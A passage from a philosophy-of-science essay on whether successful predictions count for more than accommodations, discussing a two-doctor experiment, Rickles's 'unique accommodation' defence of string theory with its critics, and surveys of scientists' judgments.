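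The preference for the doctor who predicted the results was clear in the ratings of reliability, but in the ratings of probability it was significant on only one of two statistical tests. When participants explained their ratings, 29 favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the other doctor and 59 had no preference. Some of the 13 thought that a careful doctor should wait for the results. Others suspected the doctor who made the prediction of looking only for confirmation, although he had no control over the tests.

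It is surprising that so many were indifferent. There are 1,140 ways to choose three tests out of twenty, so the first doctor was very unlikely to have succeeded by guessing. But his success may show only that he knew which results go with those symptoms, whatever the disease. The experiment had only one prediction, and both diagnoses used the same test results, so the first doctor's success may also have made the other diagnosis look better.

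### String theory and unique accommodation

String theorists have had to make their case almost entirely from known results, because direct tests would need energies far beyond what any accelerator can reach. In their theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings. The equations require ten dimensions, so theorists suppose that six of them are curled up too small to notice. The shape of these six determines which particles and forces we see.

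Particles of matter come in three families, so the electron, for example, has two heavier relatives. In the versions of string theory that physicists studied most in the 1980s, the number of families is half the size of the Euler number, a whole number that describes the shape of the theory's hidden dimensions. The simplest suitable shape has an Euler number of −200, which would give 100 families. Physicists therefore looked for shapes with an Euler number of 6 or −6, and the mathematicians Gang Tian and Shing-Tung Yau found one, though others exist. The three families are an accommodation because physicists used the known number of families to choose the shape.

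Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, argues that explaining already known results can still count in a theory's favour if no other theory can do it. He takes the idea from Brush's work on relativity, which was the only theory to explain Mercury's orbit. Rickles says established physics cannot explain why there are three families of particles or why the forces have the form they do, whereas string theory can produce something like the known particles along with gravity. He calls this "unique accommodation" and adds that it is not trivial, because string theory rules out infinitely many other combinations of forces.

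The usual reply is that string theory is too flexible. Physicists often put the number of possible versions as high as 10⁵⁰⁰, and Rickles himself concedes that the theory has lost much of its early uniqueness. If, for illustration, one version in a million gives the known particles and all versions are equally probable beforehand, string theory gives those particles a probability of one in a million. The particles would then favour string theory over a rival that rules them out, but they would favour a rival that requires them over string theory by a million to one. Being the only theory to fit the facts is evidence against the rivals that exist today, but it is little evidence against ones that nobody has thought of. Relativity's success with Mercury's orbit was different because nobody could adjust the result.

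Rickles also points to a prediction in pure mathematics. In string theory, two different hidden shapes can produce the same physics, so physicists can replace a hard calculation on one with an easier one on the other. In 1991 they used this method to count the curves of various degrees on a shape with Euler number −200. Their results for the first two degrees, 2,875 and 609,250, agreed with known values. For the third they got 317,206,375. Mathematicians at first calculated a different number, then found a mistake in their computer program and agreed with the physicists.

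The physicist Lee Smolin objects that false theories can also produce good mathematics. Lord Kelvin's idea that atoms are knots in the ether led to the mathematical theory of knots, but atoms are not knots. A more basic difficulty is that the number of curves would be the same whatever matter consisted of, so the calculation supports the physicists' mathematics but not the existence of strings. Rickles claims only that such successes make the theory more credible and reasonable to pursue while experiments are out of reach.

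The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Roman Frigg hold that string theory has made progress in unifying and explaining known facts, but that there is little reason to believe it without testable predictions. Rickles answers that their standard would count against nearly all research on combining gravity with quantum theory. That may be true, but it is not a reason to believe any of these theories, because it can be reasonable to work on a theory long before it is reasonable to believe it.

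### From what scientists do to what they should do

Schindler argues that philosophers cannot dismiss his survey, because they have long used case histories as evidence for their own views and because scientists are the ones who have to weigh the evidence. But scientists can share a mistaken view; Fowlie, for instance, thinks physicists commonly read too much into small p-values.

Scerri and Worrall offer an account of how evidence ought to count, and they expect experts to follow it in practice. They allow that a successful forecast may have a special psychological effect, especially on the public. That is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute with historical evidence, because they could attribute any apparent preference for prediction to psychology.

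Evidence about how scientists have judged theories is more useful for checking factual claims in the philosophers' arguments. Maher's argument from Mendeleev depends on chemists having changed their minds in the way he described, and the records can show whether they did. Neither the survey nor the two-doctor experiment tests whether experts overlook the kind of fudging that worried Lipton.

Advising scientists on how much weight to give prediction also requires knowing whether theories that predicted their evidence later did better than theories that accommodated it. The histories cannot show this, because historians have mostly studied famous successes such as relativity and the periodic table. A fair comparison would have to include theories that made a correct prediction and later failed.
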